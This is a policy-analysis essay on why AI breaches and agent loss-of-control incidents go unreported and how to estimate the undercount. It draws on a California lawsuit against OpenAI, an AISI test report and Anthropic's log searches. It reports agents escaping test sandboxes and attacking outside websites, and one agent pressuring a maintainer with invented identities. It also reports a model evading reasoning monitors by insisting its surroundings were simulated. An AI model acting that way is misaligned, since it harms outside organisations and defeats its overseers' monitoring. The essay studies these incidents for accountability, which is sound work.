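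Some confidential channels exist. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Among companies, the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. Neither channel is open to the public. By contrast, the federal guidance recommends sharing details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA.

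The case for secrecy also weakens with time. The thief already knows how the theft worked, so hiding the method protects only against other thieves, and only until developers have fixed the flaw. A law could keep a report confidential for a year and then require the final version to be published, except for any passage the developer showed was still dangerous or still a trade secret.

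## Why breaches go unreported

Even if California published every report it received, the public still wouldn't learn about breaches that nobody reported. The undercount is the number of breaches that happened but aren't in the official figures. Some are missing because companies broke the law, but a breach can also be left out when everyone involved followed the law.

### From 40 thefts to six reports

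A theft of model weights has to get through five steps to appear in an official count:

1. Detection: the developer notices the theft, or an outsider tells it.
2. Escalation: whoever knows passes the news up to the people who decide about reports, usually lawyers and senior managers.
3. Judgement: those people conclude that the law requires a report.
4. Reporting: the company sends one.
5. Counting: the agency includes the theft in its figures.

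The table follows 40 imaginary thefts. The percentages are assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Step | Share that gets through | Thefts remaining | Thefts lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Escalation | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Judgement | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Reporting | 75% | 6 | 2 |
| Counting | 100% | 6 | 0 |

The agency counts six of the 40 thefts, or 15%. Only two of the 34 it misses are ones a company knew it had to report and didn't. Enormous fines for late or missing reports would therefore add very little to the count, even if they worked perfectly.

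| Change, with everything else the same | Reports |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Staff pass up every theft they detect | 7.5 |
| Full compliance: companies send every report they know they owe | 8 |
| Perfect detection | 12 |
| A definition that covers every theft | 12 |
| Perfect detection and the broader definition together | 24 |

Because the shares multiply, raising one step to 100% divides the final count by that step's old share. Raising reporting from 75% to 100% increases the count by a third, while raising either detection or judgement from 50% to 100% doubles it.

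In practice the steps affect one another. A broader definition would cover thefts that companies consider minor, and companies might report a smaller share of those. If the definition covered all 16 thefts that reached the lawyers but companies reported only 60% of them, the agency would receive about 10 reports instead of 12. The example also assumes that the eight thefts lost at the judgement step fall outside the law, but a company can misread the law and fail to report a theft that it covers. A real investigator would want to count these two cases separately.

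### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions for clients, publishes the best-known figures on detection. According to its *M-Trends 2026* report, intruders in the cases it investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 days the year before. The median was about four months for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs under false identities. Across all cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time and otherwise heard from outsiders such as the police, a security company or the attackers.

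The 14-day median is less reassuring for AI developers than it sounds. Ransomware gangs lower it by announcing themselves to get paid. Someone stealing model weights has no reason to do that, so the espionage cases are probably a better comparison.

The median also leaves out undetected intrusions, because investigators can measure how long an intruder stayed only after discovering the intrusion. The median could be 14 days whether companies detect nearly all intrusions or only a few. The 50% in the example is therefore a guess that Mandiant's figures neither support nor contradict.

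Nearly half of the victims in Mandiant's data learned of their breach from an outside warning. A developer whose weights were stolen would probably get such a warning only if the thief published them, tried to sell them or used them conspicuously.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. A letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. If the agents had instead copied OpenAI's weights to a rented server, there would have been no outside victim to alert the company.

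OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. KQED reports that the agents went from machine to machine inside its research network until they found one with internet access. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Other developers may have the same weakness. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress from evaluators, including METR, that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

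### News that stops inside the company

California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment. Better monitoring might help if staff missed the signs, but if someone saw them and did nothing, the failure was in escalation, and more alerts could make it worse.

A developer can detect a breach quickly and still be slow to act on it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to the account of the complaint in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Two hours is a relatively short delay in this field, and OpenAI did disclose the episode.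 But if reviewers took two hours to act when concern about escapes was high, they could take much longer in an ordinary month.

Some evidence on how often staff report attacks internally comes from other industries. In 2023 Keeper Security, which sells password software, surveyed 400 IT and security leaders in North America and Europe. It reported that 41% of attacks were not disclosed to the company's own leadership. Among respondents who admitted failing to report an attack, the most common reasons were fear of repercussions (43%), thinking a report unnecessary (36%) and forgetting (32%). The survey relied on people's recollections, and Keeper benefits when companies worry about security, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The reasons are plausible, though, and the last suggests that many attacks go unreported without anyone deciding to hide them.

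It is harder to establish whether fear contributes to underreporting at AI developers. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, but no court has tested that claim. In August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's asked OpenAI to make sure no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Their request shows they considered retaliation a risk, but it is not evidence that any had occurred.

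Some rules, like the federal one on health data, treat an employee's knowledge of a breach as the company's own. This gives managers a reason to set up a way for employees to report breaches internally, but the agency still receives nothing until someone uses it.

### The 2023 intrusion that OpenAI kept private

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this on 4 July 2024. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

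OpenAI had detected the breach and reported it internally to its top executives, so the first two steps worked. The executives then decided that nobody outside the company needed to know, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and because they did not consider the incident a threat to national security. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

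The first reason follows the logic of data-breach law, which didn't require OpenAI to notify anyone. But the hacker took information about how the company designed its AI, which a rival or a foreign intelligence service would want.

The second reason depends on OpenAI having identified the hacker correctly, which no outside agency could check. Even if the identification was correct, a private individual could still sell stolen information to a government.

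The published account of the OpenAI breach describes a theft of conversations, so a public announcement would have given readers little they could act on. The case for telling the FBI is much stronger. A confidential call would have done almost no harm to the company's reputation, and the bureau could have compared the hacker with others it knew about.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who joined after the intrusion, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

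The new state laws would probably not have led the company to report the breach. The hacker took no weights and hurt nobody, so the incident would fall outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act today. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have to decide whether the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, and a company that had already chosen not to call the FBI might well conclude that it was not.

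### What silence is worth

A company that discloses a breach is certain to face lawyers' fees and awkward questions from customers. A company that says nothing risks a larger loss, but only if the breach is discovered. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, estimated the losses in both cases from share prices, comparing attacks that American listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered.

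Disclosed attacks were associated with a fall of about 0.7% in the company's value, and withheld attacks with a fall of about 3.6% in the month they were discovered. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

If disclosed and withheld attacks were equally bad, a company would gain from silence whenever the chance of discovery was below 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. The researchers think the withheld attacks were worse, so disclosing them would have cost more than 0.7%, which makes the break-even chance higher. The chance of discovering stolen weights would often be below that level, because there may be nobody outside the company to notice the theft. However, the study could include only secrets that eventually came out, and companies that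 keep secrets well may differ from those that don't. Investors may also have punished the concealment itself, in which case part of the 3.6% would not reflect the attack's severity.

Bitdefender, a security company, asked about this behaviour more directly when it surveyed more than 400 IT and security professionals at large companies in the United States and five European countries for a 2023 report. Of these, 42% said they had at some point been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew it should be reported, and 30% said they had kept one confidential. In Bitdefender's 2025 survey of 1,200 professionals, 58% said they had been given such an instruction. The 2025 survey covered a slightly different set of countries, which may explain part of the rise. A person could also answer yes because of one episode in a long career, so the 58% is not the share of breaches that companies hide.

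For about seven months from July 2022, FBI agents had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang with more than 1,500 victims around the world, and could see whom it had attacked, which is better evidence than a survey. The bureau's director said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. All of them knew about the attack, because Hive had demanded money. In the example of 40 thefts, companies report six of the 16 that reach their lawyers, or 37.5%, nearly twice the rate among Hive's victims. But many of those victims had no duty to tell the police, and a developer with a clear legal duty should report more often.

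A legal duty to report doesn't entirely remove the temptation to hide a breach. In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had taken data about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through the company's programme that rewards people for finding software flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony.

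Uber's staff had detected the breach, and its chief executive knew about it. The company had to disclose breaches, but Sullivan recast this one as paid research, which it did not have to disclose. An AI developer could do something similar, with less dishonesty, by recording an intrusion as a test or an agent's escape as an interesting research finding. Auditors should therefore also read a company's records of incidents it decided not to report.

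### Reports that the agency does not count

The government handles the last step, which can fail on a very large scale. American medical device manufacturers must report malfunctions and injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a public database that doctors use to check a device's record. For some products, the agency let manufacturers send summaries to a separate database that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database received 84 reports in 2016 and the hidden one received nearly 10,000. The manufacturers had complied with the arrangement, but a surgeon looking at the public figures would have thought staplers almost never failed. The agency ended the programme and released the data in 2019.

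Agencies also leave reports out for better reasons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, lists only the events it considers significant. California's annual summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a backlog of unreviewed reports would lower the count.

The total also depends on what the office counts as one incident. Suppose it merges two of the six reports in the example because they concern the same intruder, and decides that another does not meet the legal definition. Its annual summary would then show four incidents, a tenth of the thefts that happened. Adding up the totals of four authorities could also overstate the number, because a theft that the developer reported to all four would be counted four times.

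### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It is the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The lawsuit is also the best public evidence of how many incidents one developer knew about but had not published.

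The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. It wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

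Much of the complaint concerns incidents beyond Hugging Face, including ones involving the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state also alleges that swarms of agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. California says OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

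The dispute over information began before the lawsuit. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and then served a subpoena for more details about model security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Headwaters Wire reports that it was served on 30 September. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" it knew about. Bonta said that dozens of incidents lacked detailed information, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

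### What the figures 27 and 80 count

By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents when the lawsuit was filed, IBTimes UK reports. But according to the complaint, the company recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR notes that outside researchers had also found fewer incidents than OpenAI admitted to.

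Officials have used several versions of the larger figure. Headwaters Wire points out that the state's press release has "at least 80", and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Readers who see that phrase beside "Hugging Face attack" could easily think there were 80 attacks, and both IBTimes UK articles warn against that reading. The company reported losing control that many times, but nobody has shown that an agent attacked someone, or even reached an outside system, each time. The 80 could include an agent that got onto the internet during a test and did little there. Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack as one incident, although some 700 agents took part.

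Dividing 27 by 80 suggests that OpenAI disclosed about a third of its incidents, but this holds only if both figures use the same unit and cover the same events. One public post might describe several losses of control. The larger figure covers testing, while the public reports might include events from internal use. OpenAI was also still reviewing old activity during the autumn, so it may have found some incidents too recently to have written them up. The gap is more than 50, so these explanations probably don't account for all of it, but the public has no list to check them against.

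OpenAI's disclosures also seem inconsistent with its own policy. Reuters reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, most of the incidents counted by the state were still unpublished, according to the state's figures.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, he said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, but he did not explain the difference between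 27 and 80. He has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more such cases than one that doesn't.

The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it believes but has not yet proved. No court has ruled on any of them.

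### Failing to publish and failing to report

Even if both figures are right and count the same thing, the gap between them would not show that OpenAI broke a reporting law. Several kinds of omission are easy to confuse, and they have different legal consequences.

| Omission | Does California law forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Not publishing an incident | Not in general, though silence could help to make a company's public safety claims misleading |
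| Not reporting an incident to Cal OES | Only if it meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident |
| Not telling the owner of a system that an agent entered | SB 53 has no such duty |
| Not answering a subpoena | Yes, unless the company has a valid objection |

Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so OpenAI could have reported some of the unpublished incidents to Cal OES without the public knowing. It could also have published all 80 incidents and still violated SB 53 by failing to send Cal OES a required report.

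OpenAI probably did not have to report most of the 80 events, given that Cal OES did not consider even the Hugging Face breach reportable. The company had completed the first two of the five steps, at least by the time it answered Bonta's office: it had detected the events, and somebody had passed them up the chain. Most then went unreported at the third step because the legislature's definition did not cover them.

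The complaint's title page cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. The $2,500 penalties come from the unfair-competition statute, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a violation. Bonta's main theory is therefore that OpenAI endangered people and misled them about it, and the missing incidents are part of the evidence. If he wins on that theory, other developers will have to be more careful about what they promise, but they still won't have to report a loss of control that SB 53 doesn't cover.

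The lawsuit may also lead developers to count fewer incidents. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 itself, and within weeks it was the most quoted number in a case against the company. Other developers following the case now have a reason to search their old transcripts less thoroughly and to define a loss of control as narrowly as they can.

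## Estimating how many breaches are missing

Analysts can sometimes estimate how many events an official count leaves out, but they must first decide what counts as one breach. In July 2026, a single test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, produced totals from 1 to 19, depending on the unit counted.

### One test, several totals

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer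 to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 |
| Models that took such actions | 2 of 7 |
| Declared security incidents | 1 |

Runs are the best unit for comparing models, because AISI knows how many there were. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so even these rates need careful interpretation. Counting actions better shows how much outsiders had to deal with. A regulator looking for causes to fix would count one incident, and AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents.

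Public databases can group events at several organisations into one entry. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations in tests that year, and the OECD's international incident monitor covers all three in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The AI Incident Database groups Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's response and a press report about a second affected company under a single incident.

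For stolen weights, a sensible unit would be one connected campaign by one intruder against one developer, with the number of models and transfers also recorded. Without a stated unit, nobody can say how large the gap between two counts is, as with the 27 losses of control that OpenAI published and the 80 it admitted.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. The same arithmetic works on two lists of incidents. Suppose a regulator has 12 incidents, outside sources such as journalists and researchers have 9, and 4 appear on both lists. The regulator has 4 of the 9 incidents that outsiders found, so it seems to hear about four-ninths of all incidents. If its 12 are four-ninths of the total, the total is 12 × 9 / 4 = 27. The two lists together contain 17 different incidents, so an estimated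 10 are on neither.

With so few matches, the simple formula tends to overestimate the total, and with none it divides by zero. The usual correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one at the end, which gives (13 × 10 / 5) − 1 = 25 breaches, 8 of them on neither list. The conventional margin of error is about 12 either way, so the real total could be anywhere from the 17 already known to about 37. If an official fails to see that two entries describe the same event and counts three matches instead of four, the corrected estimate rises from 25 to 31.5.

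The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Famous cases violate this assumption because both the regulator and outsiders hear about them. The extra matches make the regulator's coverage look better than it is and lower the estimate. If all four matches were as famous as the Hugging Face breach, setting them aside would leave eight lesser-known incidents on the regulator's list and five on the outsiders', with no overlap. The corrected formula would then give 53 lesser-known incidents, or 57 in total with the four famous ones. The 57 is unreliable, because lists with no overlap provide almost no information about the upper limit, but 25 could clearly be far too low.

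The estimate can also be biased upward. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. A month earlier, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described further activity that independent researchers had traced to agents apparently built by OpenAI. Putting 19 and 12 into the formula would give an estimate that is much too high, because the researchers presented the 12 websites as additions to what was already public, and a list of new finds leaves out the overlap that the formula needs. The two lists also count different things, incidents and websites, and the researchers attributed the new sites to a single swarm of agents.

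The researchers' own lists might be more useful. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of researchers found more than ten undisclosed websites between them. If each group published everything it found, including sites that others had already reported, analysts could compare the lists and estimate how many sites all six groups missed.

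Some lists that look independent rely on what the companies themselves disclosed. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 cases come from documents that Anthropic published with its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, so the list can't be used to check how much those two companies disclose. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

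Somebody may still know about an incident that is missing from both lists. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to an earlier article by Nolan (2026). The two-list method estimates how many incidents are on neither list, but it can't separate those a company kept quiet from those it never noticed.

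### Searching old logs

A developer can search its own records for missed breaches. To estimate the total number of breaches from what it finds, it needs to know what share of the relevant records it searched and what share of the breaches in them the search detects. If a search covers 60% of the relevant logs and detects 80% of the breaches in them, it should find 48% of the total. If it finds six breaches, the estimated total is 6 / 0.48 = 12.5.

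Several organisations made such searches in 2026.

| Search | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 test runs | 3 incidents in 6 runs |
| Anthropic, after a gap came to light in August | About 481 million transcripts | The same 3 and a fourth; nothing else as severe |
| OpenAI, from July | Historical agent logs, over several months | About two dozen behaviours by mid-September |
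| AISI, July | All 122 runs of one evaluation | 19 actions in 10 runs |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic says this quick search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them.

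The July result is not a sound basis for estimating the number of breaches elsewhere, because that search concentrated on hacking tests where the model might have had internet access, and breaches of this kind are far more likely there than in ordinary training. Three incidents in 141,006 runs would imply about 10,000 in 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic found four.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is limited evidence that it works. A search that detected only half of all breaches would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic's staff knew what those four looked like when they designed the search. Treating the two searches as two lists gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, with none missing, but the same company ran both searches on its own records, so they probably miss some of the same breaches.

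The reported result also depends on a severity threshold, since finding "nothing as severe" does not rule out lesser events, such as the false police tip that Anthropic discovered later in September. A week before the fourth incident became public, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The same questions matter for any log review, because even a large set of transcripts provides little evidence if the dangerous ones are not in it.

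OpenAI's review shows how slowly incidents can come to light. It had found roughly two dozen undesirable behaviours by mid-September, and the company warned that a complete picture could take months, according to Daily Pakistan's *ChatGPT Privacy Scare as over Users Pictures Leaked by OpenAI AI Agents*. Most of the 19 incidents that Forlini counted happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. A count made in October would make the late summer look safer than the spring even if nothing had improved, because fewer of the recent incidents would have surfaced.

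Old alerts can also mislead the searcher. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found its monitoring had in some cases treated an agent's failure to retrieve information as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, although requests had gone out. Searching only for events that the original system had marked as serious would have missed these cases.

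A search also can't find records the developer did not keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can ask for them. Staff messages would be worth keeping too. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was.

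A late discovery should also raise the estimate of how many breaches remain hidden. When Anthropic learned that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its bioweapon filters, it concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Using the attacker's records

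The most reliable estimate comes from a complete list of victims, which usually only the attacker has. The FBI had one for the Hive ransomware gang because it had got into the gang's control panel. The Record reports that agents offered decryption keys to more than 1,300 of the victims.

If about 20% of victims reported, as the FBI's director estimated, there were about five attacks for every one reported. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) applies his estimate to the seven-month operation, but it is not entirely clear which victims he was counting. About 260 victims reported if he meant the 1,300 who were offered keys, or about 300 if he meant the 1,500 in the U.S. Department of Justice's total, but the multiplier is five either way.

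The 20% reporting rate covers victims of one ransomware gang, Hive, "across the globe" (Kochman, 2023, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*). All of them knew about the attack, so the figure measures willingness to report and leaves out detection, which is probably the larger problem for stolen weights. Multiplying reports of stolen weights by five would therefore be a mistake.

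When an AI agent is the attacker, the developer's logs record its intrusions, which makes it possible to measure how often victims notice them. Anthropic was at first able to reach two of the three organisations that its models had entered, and neither had detected the intrusion. Two cases are weak evidence, because even if victims noticed half of all intrusions, both would go unnoticed a quarter of the time. OpenAI could produce a much better figure, because it has notified dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour. If it asked each one whether it had already noticed and published the totals, outsiders would have a detection rate for this kind of breach.

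### Staging breaches

A developer can also hire outside testers to stage thefts, then count how many its staff detect, how many reach its lawyers, and how many the lawyers decide would have to be reported. Suppose the testers stage 20 thefts of dummy files. Staff detect 12, the lawyers hear of 9, and they conclude that 6 would require a report, so 30% of the staged thefts would be reported. If the regulator has received 6 reports of real thefts from developers with similar defences, the implied number of real thefts is 6 / 0.3 = 20.

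With twenty tests, the true pass rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 12% and 54%, which puts the number of real thefts between about 11 and 50. The intermediate results are more useful because they show the steps at which thefts are missed. In this example, eight tests fail at detection and only three fail at each of the next two steps.

No developer seems to have published a test of the whole chain, but Anthropic has tested part of it by checking its monitors against its known incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A filter used in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, in which the model published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to treat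 the harm as unreal.

Replaying known incidents probably overstates how well monitors detect breaches, since developers build new monitors with those incidents in mind. Fresh tests are also limited, because testers can stage only the attacks they think of. Anthropic admits it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. AISI's alarm went off because the agent used Tor, which is conspicuous, so staged thefts should include some that use ordinary connections and move the data slowly.

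The reporting step is the hardest to test. Lawyers who know that a theft is a drill have nothing to lose by reporting it, so the pass rate at that step will be higher than it would be for a real theft. If they don't know, they may send the government a false report. The regulator could keep a sealed list of the drills and discard any reports about them, though the developer would have to trust the regulator with the list.

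### What could work for stolen weights

Thefts of frontier weights should be rare, and those by skilled thieves may go undetected, so the two-list method is almost useless for counting them. If the regulator knows of one theft and journalists know of one, the corrected formula gives a total of 1 when the two are the same theft and 3 when they are different. The formula also can't account for thefts that no one has detected, because they have no chance of being on either list.

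Log searches are more promising, but they would need different logs from the transcripts of agent activity used in the 2026 reviews. A human intruder who copies files from a server leaves no transcript, so the developer would have to search records of file access and outgoing traffic, and could search only as far back as it had kept them. Finding nothing would be reassuring if the traffic records were complete and covered two years, but not if they were patchy and covered three months.

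Attackers' records are the only evidence that could reveal a theft once every log is gone. They might come from a seized server, a defector or an intelligence operation against a foreign service. Nobody can plan on getting them, and a government that obtained them might keep them secret to protect its source. Even one such discovery would still be very useful, because officials could check whether the developer knew about the theft and whether it reported it.

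Staged thefts are the best method for regular use because they don't require a real theft. They show what share of thefts would go unreported. They can't show how many thefts occurred, but they help limit how many could plausibly have occurred without a report. If 30% of staged thefts are reported, five real thefts would produce no reports 17% of the time, and nine would do so only 4% of the time. An office that received no reports could consider nine thefts unlikely but couldn't rule out five. If 90% are reported, even two real thefts would both go unreported only 1% of the time. These figures assume that each theft has the same chance of being reported, which is generous because a skilled thief will do better than the testers and the same thief may strike twice.

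### Reading California's first totals

The first official figures should come from the annual summary that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, each summary covers incidents the office has reviewed since the previous one. Since there is no earlier summary, the first should cover incidents reviewed since the reporting duty began in January 2026.

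The figure will therefore count incidents by the date they are reviewed. An incident from December 2026 that a developer discovers in May 2027 could first appear in the 2028 report. Cal OES must also leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It isn't clear whether this allows the office to drop an incident from the total or only to withhold its details.

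A total of zero would be quite possible, and it would have at least three explanations.

| Why the total is zero | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| No serious incidents happened | Developers catch nearly all staged breaches, and thorough log searches find nothing |
| The definition is too narrow | Serious events become public, and the office considers them outside the law |
| Developers detect too little | Outsiders, or old logs, keep revealing events months after they happened |

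For losses of control, the events of 2026 support the second and third explanations. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the legal threshold, so a year with zero reports could still include an attack by some 700 agents on another company. Late discovery was also common. According to the dates Mediafax gives, OpenAI identified its agent's entry into an Australian government portal 54 days after it happened, and Australia learned of it after 84 days.

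A count of zero would be even less informative about stolen weights. SB 53's harm condition keeps almost all real thefts out of the count, so any number of them could have occurred.

A total above zero needs similar care. If Cal OES reports three incidents, readers need to know whether that means three reports, three causes or three affected organisations, and which of the law's four kinds they belong to. The number of reports the office received but judged to be outside the definition would also help, because it would show how much the definition excludes. The law does not expressly require the office to publish that number, but nothing in the reporting section seems to prevent it from doing so in aggregate.

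A rise in reported breaches from one year to the next may be good news, because developers may be finding and reporting more of them. OpenAI published six reports on 16 September, when it announced its disclosure policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and its disclosure page listed 19 incidents a month later. Most of the 19 had happened in the spring, so the increase mainly reflects the search for earlier incidents and their publication. If California's total rises after developers improve their monitoring, the legislature should check when the incidents happened before concluding that AI has become more dangerous. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and a count would be poor evidence if it didn't give dates or state what was being counted.

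The state will also hold a second list, because from January 2027 the Attorney General must report separately each year on what employees of frontier developers have disclosed under the Act's whistleblower provisions. Outsiders won't be able to match the two lists, because both will be anonymised and aggregated. Officials with access to the originals could match them, and could also include the reports that members of the public send to Cal OES. If employees described nine qualifying incidents and developers had reported only four of them, the state would have its first direct evidence of an undercount, even if the numbers were too small for the formula.

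## Getting more breaches detected and reported

A developer that has found a breach and cares only about money will report it if reporting costs less than silence. The expected cost of silence is the chance of discovery multiplied by the costs that would follow, including the fine for not reporting, lawsuits and lost customers. At a 20% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine adds $200,000 to that expected cost.

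### What a missed report costs

California, New York and the EU can all impose their maximum fines for a missed report, but only under certain conditions. The two states can fine only large frontier developers, and only if the event met the legal definition of a reportable incident, so they cannot fine a developer for hiding a theft that has hurt nobody. The size of California's fine depends on the severity of the violation. The European Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must keep the fine proportionate.

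The table assumes that a developer's worldwide turnover is $20 billion and that a confidential report costs it $500,000 in staff and legal time, though the $500,000 figure is a guess.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance of discovery | Chance of discovery at which the fine alone exceeds $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $200,000 | 50% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 | 50% |
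| New York, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 | 17% |
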